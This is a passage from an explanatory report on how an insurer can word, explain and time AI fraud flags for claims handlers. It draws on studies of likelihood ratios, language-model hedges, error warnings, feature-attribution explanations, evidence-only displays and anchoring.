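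People usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, but perhaps only crudely. In the theft experiment, they treated ratios of 450 and 495,000 about the same. In another, they responded similarly to 5 and 55, and similarly to everything from 550 to 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers may sort ratios into low and high, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, handlers would barely distinguish a ratio of 4 from one of 18. The idea is tentative because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways.

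Numbers may also encourage the prosecutor's fallacy of reading a ratio of 18 as odds of 18 to 1. Sjerps and Ypma say they see this mistake very often, whatever the format. Experiments give conflicting rates. In one study, 93% of people who had seen a numerical ratio failed to reject a statement containing the fallacy. But when researchers asked people for their own estimates before and after the evidence, only 2% to 17% gave answers consistent with the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants in the first kind of test just agreed with wording that looked familiar.

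The review is also critical of the experiments themselves:

- Seven papers gave a ratio for where a trace came from but asked participants about guilt. A person could fully accept that the suspect's shoe made the mark and still doubt that the suspect committed the crime.
- Some studies took answers as percentages. Someone who uses only whole numbers from 1 to 99 can't express an effective ratio above 9,801, however well they understand a ratio of 1 million.
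- Some compared the beliefs of one group before the evidence with those of a different group after it.
- Participants may have had good reasons to discount the number. They gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoe mark, which could reflect doubts about shoe marks and not confusion about ratios.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows the best way to present a likelihood ratio. They still advise researchers to concentrate on numbers, alone or with words, because a label has no definite meaning apart from the numbers someone has assigned to it. This argument is theoretical, but the results on weak evidence also support it.

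Explaining the ratio seems an obvious remedy, but most of the studies hadn't tried it. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people a video of expert testimony with a ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what the ratio meant and how to use it. Leaving out those who started at even odds, for whom the correct answer and the fallacy look identical, the review gives these results:

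| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated their odds by the stated ratio | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues don't consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped. But the explanation was flawed, because its example used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case and started from even odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy. A better explanation might work, but an insurer shouldn't rely on a paragraph of instructions to teach handlers statistics.

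Charts haven't helped much either. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests showing readers a table of how the evidence would change various starting odds. In an experiment covered by the review, former jurors and people from the jury pool saw a ratio of 25. Their median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 with the number alone and between 4.1 and 5.4 with a conversion chart. However, the chart used percentages, not odds.

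Unlike an expert witness, the insurer knows the starting odds, so it can do the multiplication itself and tell the handler that about 27% of flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent.

### Hedges from language models

A language model that writes a fraud report doesn't follow a verbal scale unless the insurer gives it one. It may write "this strongly suggests fraud" about one claim and "I'm not sure, but this may be fraud" about another, and the handler has to guess what the difference means.

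Kim, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment in which about 400 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

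The result is encouraging, but it comes from medical questions with known answers, so it can't show how handlers would respond to a hedged accusation. The weak evidence effect suggests that they might take "I'm not sure, but this may be fraud" as a reason to clear the customer. That would protect honest claimants but also let through frauds that the model had correctly identified.

A hedge is useful only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and became better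 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This approach needs a good measure of confidence, and a language model's raw confidence is often badly calibrated. An insurer can check the phrases directly against past outcomes. Suppose the model wrote "strong signs of fraud" in 200 reports and 80 of those claims proved fraudulent. At this insurer, the phrase means about a 40% chance of fraud. If "some signs of fraud" also means about 40%, the difference in wording is misleading and the insurer should remove it.

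It would be safer still for the insurer's software to choose the phrase. The software can insert a fixed sentence based on the calibrated probability, and the model can write the rest of the report. The insurer would then have to stop the model from adding its own "strongly" or "clearly" elsewhere, because the handler would read those words too.

### General warnings that AI can err

Many AI products display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, which is equally true of every report. A hedge about a particular case, such as "The system has not checked whether the plumber's business exists," is different because it gives the handler something to do and would be false if the system had checked.

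Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested general warnings in three experiments with 616 participants in total. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples into healthy and diseased, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. For 60 images they saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system, which was wrong ten times, always about the same type of image. They then sorted 25 more images without recommendations. The warning appeared once, before the task.

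| Experiment | Message | Followed wrong recommendations: with message | Without message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy. The group told about the 20% error rate did better than the group told about the accuracy, but the difference could be due to chance. Only the error-rate group did clearly better than people who received no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

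The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third while the AI was on. In the third experiment, people who had no AI help got 4% of the same images wrong. People who used the AI made about eight times as many errors, even though they had just read that AI makes mistakes.

After the AI was switched off, the error rates on those images were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for those who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to keep copying the AI's mistake, because the warned group was no longer clearly worse than the group that had never had AI help. But the warned group wasn't clearly better than the unwarned group either, so the third experiment is weak evidence that the warning gives lasting protection.

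The task was also very easy. Anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see that the AI was wrong, so a little extra caution was enough to correct the mistake. But a handler can't tell whether an invoice is genuine just by looking at it for longer. The easy task also makes it hard to know whether a warning would lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute found no sign of this in the first experiment, but they cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

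A warning on every report can make handlers more cautious overall, but it can't show them which flags are wrong. It appears on fraudulent and honest claims alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If it led the insurer's handlers to dismiss an extra 10% of all flags, they would spare 49 honest customers a month and miss 18 more frauds. That could be an improvement if handlers had been upholding nearly every flag, but a loss if they were already dismissing flags out of habit. Handlers who see the same sentence 670 times a month will probably also stop reading it, a problem that a single warning before a short task can't reveal.

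If the insurer wants a standing message, stating the share of false flags is better than making a general statement about AI. "About 73 of every 100 flagged claims are honest" corrects a specific and likely mistake, the belief that most flags are right. The message suits both training and the report.

A warning can also be limited to the cases that need it. Sjerps and Ypma explain that the Netherlands Forensic Institute adds a text box to reports on matches from database searches. These searches produce many good leads but also a few false ones, and there may be no other evidence against the person. The insurer's flags also come from searching 10,000 claims a month, and most of them are false. The insurer could add, "The model selected this claim from all of this month's claims, and nobody has yet found other evidence of fraud." It should remove that sentence once a handler finds other evidence.

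### Four wordings of one suspicion

Forensic experts can express a single finding in very different ways. Martire, in *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, gives four versions of a finding about a shoe mark, from the flat statement that the suspect's shoe made it to a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The insurer has a similar choice when it describes the 27% suspicion attached to the water-damage claim with the late invoice:

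| Wording | What supports it | How a handler could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but this claim may be fraudulent." | Almost any flag would | As a reason to clear the claim, or as a polite accusation |
| "The flag provides moderate support for fraud." | The ratio of 18 and a published scale | As "fraud is fairly likely" |
| "The model flags fraudulent claims at 18 times the rate of honest ones." | The model's measured error rates | As odds of 18 to 1, or a 95% chance of fraud |
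| "Of every 100 claims the model flags, about 27 prove fraudulent and 73 are honest." | The error rates and the base rate | As an assessment of this customer's invoice |

The first wording is true but gives the handler almost no information. The second and third are accurate, but to interpret them the handler needs to know the base rate and combine it with the ratio, which people in the experiments rarely did correctly. The fourth already includes that calculation and is the only one that gives the share of flagged claims that are honest. It is the best choice if the insurer has checked the figure against past outcomes.

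That recommendation is based mostly on arithmetic. The studies in the review by Morrison and colleagues compared ratios, random-match probabilities and labels, mostly with students, online participants and potential jurors. They didn't test a statement of how many flagged people turn out to be guilty, and courts would have good reason to object to one. Claims handlers might respond to "27 of every 100" by clearing almost every flagged claim, since most of the flagged customers are honest. The insurer can reduce that risk by stating what action a 27% chance of fraud justifies, such as a phone call to the plumber.

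None of the four wordings expresses how suspicious the invoice is. In the earlier invented examples, the late date raised the 27% to 60% or only to 33%, depending on how common such dates were among honest customers, and the insurer has no real figures on that. Calling the date "weak" or "strong" evidence would conceal that gap. The report can instead place this beside the flag, apart from the paragraph on the invoice:

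> Of every 100 claims the model flags, about 27 prove fraudulent and 73 are honest. This is an average for flagged claims, not an assessment of this invoice. The insurer has no figures on how much the late creation date should add to the suspicion. I suggest asking the plumber for the job record before paying.

If the insurer later counts late dates among its flagged claims and finds a ratio of 4, it can replace the first three sentences with one: "Of every 100 flagged claims with an invoice dated this way, about 60 are fraudulent and 40 are honest."

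## Giving reasons and evidence

A handler who receives a flag on the water-damage claim will want to know why it was flagged. How easily a reviewer can check a reason seems to matter more than how convincing it sounds. Experiments give little support to designers' common assumption that adding reasons improves decisions. Explanations of a model's score did not clearly improve the decisions of professional fraud analysts. In a fact-checking study, people did best when they saw the sources an AI system had found without its reasoning or verdict.

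### Three things called an explanation

Fraud software most often explains a score by *feature attribution*, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. SHAP, the best-known method, starts from a baseline, such as the model's average prediction, and divides the gap between the baseline and the score among the inputs. Suppose the insurer's model used only two warning signs, a late invoice date and a new policy. It scores a claim at 2% with neither sign, 10% with only the late date, 6% with only the new policy and 40% with both. If SHAP adds the date first, the date accounts for 8 points and the policy for the other 30. If it adds the policy first, the policy accounts for 4 points and the date for 34. SHAP averages the two orders, so the date gets 21 points and the policy 17, which add up to the 38-point gap between 2% and 40%.

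LIME produces a similar list by creating thousands of slightly altered copies of the case, recording the model's score for each, and fitting a simple formula that roughly reproduces those scores.

Both methods describe the model but don't test whether it is right. The 21 points show that the model treats late dates as suspicious, but they would be the same if the plumber had only sent a second copy. Different methods can also give different reasons for the same score. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the six features that each method ranked highest for the same online payments. SHAP and a similar tool called TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their features, while LIME listed one particular feature for 90% of the payments.

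A *written rationale* is an argument in prose, such as "The invoice file is newer than the claim, which suggests that someone wrote it to support the claim." It is easier to read than a list of numbers, but it mixes facts with inferences. A language model can also write a fluent rationale for either conclusion.

*Source material* is what the suspicion is based on, such as the invoice, the photographs or the policy wording. The reviewer can look at it and reach a different conclusion.

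A system can use a technical explanation to find evidence that reviewers can examine themselves. Moderators of online shooting games may have to watch hours of recorded play before they ban a suspected cheat. Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026) adapted SHAP in *XGUARDIAN* to pick out the exact frames in which a player's aim looked suspicious, which they say greatly shortens the review. The moderator can watch those frames without interpreting the SHAP values.

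### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, asked three professional analysts to review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had been too uncertain to approve or reject these payments automatically, and the researchers selected them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with a list of six features, shown in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

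| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 35.9% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 25.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 27.0% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 25.6% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 31.1% |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. When they saw only its score, they did about as well as random guessing. Adding each kind of explanation seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

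A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer in a more realistic setup, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They kept the real fraud rate of 15% for these payments and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing meaningless features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

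The researchers judged the decisions mainly by how much revenue the mistakes cost. They counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times the payment, to cover the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They counted a rejected honest payment as a loss of 0.8 times its value, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).

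| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Share of fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 9.0% |
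| With meaningless features | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.7% |

This time the score cut the average decision time by 28 seconds, apparently because the analysts referred fewer payments to a senior colleague. The share referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and since the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes, that drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

The real explanations again slowed the analysts down and did not improve their decisions on any measure. Random features did about as well. The share of fraud caught was about 10 percentage points lower with the real explanations than with the score alone, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance.

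The LIME row shows why Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted a measure based on money. Analysts who saw LIME made the most accurate decisions and lost the most revenue, because they approved more payments and most payments are legitimate. Approving every payment would have been correct about 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table.

The explanations made the analysts more confident. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They also recognised the fake explanations as poor, but did not make clearly worse decisions with them. An insurer that asked its handlers whether they liked the explanations would probably get a favourable answer that revealed little about whether the explanations improved their decisions.

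Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, so practice may have made the fake ones look better than they were. The experiment is good evidence that the lists did little to help these analysts, but weak evidence that the lists did harm. They probably helped little because the analysts already had the payment data on the screen and the lists gave them nothing new to check. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted features matched their past decisions. They also wanted the screen to display the relevant data prominently so that they didn't have to scan everything.

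### Good reasons for wrong answers

A language model can gather evidence on a case, weigh it and write up a conclusion. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in this role on simulated mobile payments. The model could look up the payment, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts involved, and how closely the payment resembled known fraudulent and legitimate ones. It then returned a verdict with a written rationale.

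Sharma chose 60 payments that the classifier was unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The language model was right about 39 of them, or 65.0%. A rule that called a payment fraudulent if the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right about 43, or 71.7%. The two disagreed on eight payments. The language model corrected the classifier on two of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on the other six, often with a coherent rationale.

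In one of these cases, someone withdrew 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The language model's rationale listed this score as the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. The model still classified the payment, which was fraudulent, as legitimate because it was more similar to the nearest legitimate example than to the nearest fraudulent one. In all eight disagreements, the language model cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate example.

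The gap of four payments could easily be chance, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The rationales are more worrying than the gap. A reviewer who read the one above would see the suspicious facts stated fairly and might conclude that the system had weighed them properly. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have to ask how often fraudulent payments resemble legitimate ones, which the rationale didn't address. This study didn't include reviewers, but a long rationale could also make them trust the system more than they should, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

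Sharma concludes that such a system is better suited to collecting and organising evidence than to overruling the classifier. This conclusion still needs testing with analysts, but it fits a much larger study in which people saw different parts of an AI system's work.

### Sources without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, October 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed comparison so far. The team asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

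The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual workers were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences and gave these 280 to people.

They then tested whether help from the AI would improve people's judgments of the doubtful sentences, even though the AI was worse at them than people were. They compared ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's output, and used separate groups of about 72 workers. The main displays had these effects, compared with no help:

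| What the workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
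| The same, with confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The displays with reasoning and a verdict helped workers most when the AI was right, with accuracy reaching 84% to 86%. They also reduced accuracy the most when the AI was wrong, even though the screen warned workers in several places that its output could mislead them. As a result, the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

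The second row is an *evidence-only display*, a report that shows the relevant material but leaves out the system's verdict, reasoning and score. It was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers who saw the display were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. The two unaided figures imply an overall average of about 67%, lower than the 69.3% that Jain and colleagues report, so the gain when the verdict was right may be smaller than 8 points.

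Quotations helped more than plain search results, presumably because they saved people the work of finding the relevant passage. To measure the effect on the whole system, the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence-only display and again took a majority vote:

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the 280 doubtful ones | 89.3% |
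| AI, with people who saw the evidence judging the 280 | 91.3% |

The last increase, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is a difference of about 37 sentences. Some of it may be due to practice, because workers from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

The benefit did not last into a further round, when the workers had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence-only display no longer made a clear difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than working alone. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people judging the doubtful sentences, although fewer people had voted on each sentence than in the first round. Giving the doubtful sentences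 to unaided people therefore accounted for 1.6 points of the 3.6-point gain over the AI alone, and practice and the display may have added about 1 point each.

### How far this applies to fraud

The insurer can't copy the whole arrangement. The AI was wrong about roughly 8% of the sentences it judged alone. That may be acceptable for fact-checking, but an insurer with that error rate would refuse many honest claims. In the insurer's most suspicious group, 10 of the 70 claims are honest, so people have to review the confident flags as well as the doubtful ones. Showing reviewers only the evidence might be less useful for the confident flags, because a verdict that is usually right would help them more.

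Fact-checkers also have easier evidence to work with, because a single quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is accurate. A document in a claim file may show that a date is odd, but it rarely shows what the customer intended. The decisive evidence may have to come from a phone call that nobody has made yet, and the display can only show the handler whom to call.

The workers who benefited were fairly new to the task. An insurer's experienced fraud handlers do theirs all day and are probably more like the practised workers in the last round, so an evidence-only display is unlikely to make them much more accurate. It might save them time, and it avoids the full display that made practised workers worse. New handlers may gain more from it.

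The fact-checkers who saw only evidence had no hint of the AI's verdict, but a handler always knows about the flag. The insurer could reduce its influence by having handlers form a view before they learn of the flag.

Despite these differences, people in both the fact-checking and fraud studies gained little from material about the model's reasoning and more from material about the case.

### What a reason costs to check

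People limit how much they check because checking takes effort. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from fields such as medicine, finance and recruitment. They concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Their review covered only journal articles about automation bias or over-reliance, so it may understate the benefits of explanations in general. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring decisions, participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly chose more accurately. Telling participants that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

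Studies seem to conflict on how simple explanations should be. One found that very simple explanations misled psychiatrists the most, while another found that complex ones overloaded people who were selecting staff. Romeo and Conti recommend a balance between simplicity and detail, but an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests a more precise answer. When 731 people solved mazes with AI help, explanations reduced over-reliance if the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, but did little if both were hard or both were easy. This makes sense if people compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the task themselves. Checking a suggested route through a large maze is much quicker than finding one, but in a tiny maze it saves almost no time.

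An experiment on car prices shows what can happen when people have no practical way to check. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, about half of them with a SHAP explanation, and could change their answer. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time and never told participants whether their answers were correct.

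On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Those who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. With both attitudes held constant, seeing the AI as more transparent was associated with fewer such switches, but not enough to offset the increase associated with the attitudes.

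Matschak and colleagues present this as a hidden drawback of explanations, which goes somewhat beyond their data. They assigned the explanations at random, but not how transparent people found the AI, and people who trust a system may be more inclined to call it transparent. Seeing an explanation was only weakly correlated with switching to a wrong answer (about 0.1), and this could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that an explanation can make an AI seem transparent without helping people spot its errors.

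The insurer can work out how much an extra check on a claim is worth. If a flagged claim has a 40% chance of being fraudulent, sending it to an investigator is worth 120 on average, using the earlier figures of a 300 cost for the investigation, a 300 cost for the harm to an honest customer and a 1,500 gain for a caught fraud. Before deciding, the handler could look for a bank payment to the plumber. Suppose such a payment exists for 70% of the honest claims like this one and 10% of the fraudulent ones.

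The check finds a payment in 46% of cases, which lowers the chance of fraud to 9%, so the handler clears the claim. In the other 54%, the chance of fraud rises to 67% and an investigation is worth 600. The check raises the average value from 120 to 0.54 × 600 = 324, so it is worth 204.

A 15-minute review costs the insurer 40, or about 2.70 a minute. Checking the bank statement costs about 5 if it is in the report and takes two minutes to read, and about 53 if the handler has to spend 20 minutes obtaining it. The insurer gains in both cases. But a handler with 15 minutes per claim has to find the 20 minutes and receives none of the 204 benefit, so may never do the longer check.

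This suggests a rule for choosing reasons. *A report should give a reason only if the reviewer can check it in the time they have, and it should put whatever they need for the check beside the reason.* If there are several such reasons, the ones most likely to change the decision should come first. For the water-damage claim, with times that are only rough guesses, the rule works like this:

| Statement in the report | How the handler could check it | Time |
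|---|---|---|
| "The late date added 21 points to the score." | No useful check, since the figure describes the model | |
| "This claim resembles known cases of invented repairs." | Find the old cases and compare them | An hour or more |
| "The invoice file has a creation date of 6 March," beside the file's details | Look at the details | Seconds |
| "Nobody has asked the plumber about the job," beside the phone number | Call the plumber | Five minutes |

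The first statement belongs in the model maintainers' records. The second could stay if the report showed the old cases. The last two are acceptable as written.

A report can include a calibrated probability even though the handler can't check a figure like 27% from one file, because the insurer has already checked it against past outcomes. A language model's rationale has no such record, so each factual statement in it needs a link to its source document, and any sentence the handler can't trace to a document should be removed.

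### When selected evidence misleads

A critic could object that an evidence-only display still contains a judgment, because the system chooses what to show, and that this judgment is harder to notice than an explicit verdict. The system could select three odd documents from a file of forty and leave the handler with a strong suspicion, even though every document is genuine. The handler can quickly check what is on the screen but would have to read the whole file to discover what is missing.

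The objection is sound, and the problem can be serious. Suppose the system runs 20 independent checks on a claim, and each gives an odd result for 10% of honest claims and 30% of fraudulent ones. An odd result on a single check chosen in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 3. But 88% of honest claims will have at least one odd result among the 20, and so will nearly all fraudulent claims. If the system reports an odd result whenever it finds one, the presence of one in the report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

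The full results could even suggest that the claim is honest. Under the same assumptions, a fraudulent claim would normally have about six odd results in 20, so exactly one is about 40 times as likely for an honest claim as for a fraudulent one. The true ratio would be much less extreme, because real checks overlap and a careful fraudster may slip up only once. Still, a report that showed the one odd result and left out the 19 normal ones could make evidence of honesty look like grounds for suspicion.

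There is some experimental evidence of the danger too. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with highlights on the areas the AI rated as important. The highlights improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to lead to false diagnoses, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

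The fact-checkers who saw selected quotations did no worse when the AI's verdict was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that in many of those cases the quotations may have been sound and the AI may have erred later, in its reasoning. They did not measure what happens when the selection is one-sided. Their display also included the search results, so the fact-checkers could see some of what the AI had left out.

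One remedy is to have the system argue for more than one conclusion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who had to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. Some saw a single suggested law with a rationale, some saw arguments for and against several laws, and some had no help. When the AI made a mistake, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion, and their wrong choices were closer to the right one. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports and sometimes made them worse.

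The two opposing arguments in the fact-checking study had no such benefit. They were twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so workers may have stopped reading. Short points for and against each explanation are more promising than two full essays, especially for a handler with 15 minutes.

A fixed list of checks is a more basic safeguard. If the insurer decides in advance which checks to run on every water-damage claim, and the report includes all the results, the system is much less able to build a case from whatever looks odd. Normal results can fit on one line, such as "17 other checks found nothing unusual", with a link to the details. The software should copy quotations directly from the documents, as Google DeepMind's did, so a language model can't alter them. It should also link to the whole file and list what the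 system could not examine.

When a report cites past cases, it should also include some that point away from fraud. Romeo and Conti describe a design by Cabitza and colleagues that shows doctors similar earlier cases, including some that contradict their first impression, and gives no AI diagnosis. For the plumber's invoice, the insurer could show the handler one earlier claim in which a late file date exposed a forgery and one in which the plumber had only sent a second copy. The handler can't tell from two examples which explanation is more common, so the report should add the overall figures once the insurer has them.

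## Choosing when the reviewer sees the flag

The insurer can tell the handler about the flag on the water-damage claim before they open the file or after they record their own view of it. It can also keep the handler's judgment separate from the system's and combine the two by a rule. Handlers who see the flag first are more inclined to agree with it. Recording a view first reduces this effect, but people then rarely change their minds, even when the system is right. In a recent comparison, combining separate judgments was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. However, this method takes more reviewers and fails if every flag counts as a vote for fraud.

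### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure it by how far a person moves from their own estimate toward someone else's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a handler would have put the chance of fraud at 20%, sees 60% on the screen and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

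*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers then worked out how much the experts' earlier estimates and the AI's estimates each contributed to the final answers:

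| | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at about 28% with no time limit and about 30% with the countdown.

Moving toward the advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the image was above 25%, a level that matters for genetic testing. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgment in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but under it the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

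The weights probably overstate the AI's influence. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and a second look partly corrects the errors of the first. Since the AI was often close to the truth, the experts' second estimates would have drifted toward its estimates even if they had never seen them. This drift would also be larger under time pressure, because the first estimates were worse. The experiment didn't include a group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how much of the shift was drift.

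### Flag first or judgment first

Unlike the pathology experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when people saw the AI's advice. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

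The flag-first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, against 65% in the judgment-first group. With so few people, that gap alone is weak evidence. The researchers also looked at findings close to 60% confidence, the level at which a red triangle appeared on the screen:

| | Reported when AI confidence was 55–59% (no flag) | Reported at 60–65% (flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag first | 20% | 48% |
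| Judgment first | 25% | 40% |

The judgment-first group rarely changed a diagnosis, so its 15-point rise must mostly reflect real differences between the X-rays. The flag-first group's rise was 28 points, which suggests that the flag added about 13 points.

Even so, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, at 91% and 90%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the judgment-first group did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Recording a diagnosis first protected these radiologists from some bad advice, but it also made them ignore a lot of good advice. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

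Judging first didn't take extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. That is encouraging for an insurer with 670 flags a month, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of human and AI judgments on a task closer to fraud review. Participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. In the first experiment, the system was right about two cases and then contradicted the statements in the third. Across two experiments, the system's wrong assessments reduced people's accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging the case themselves.

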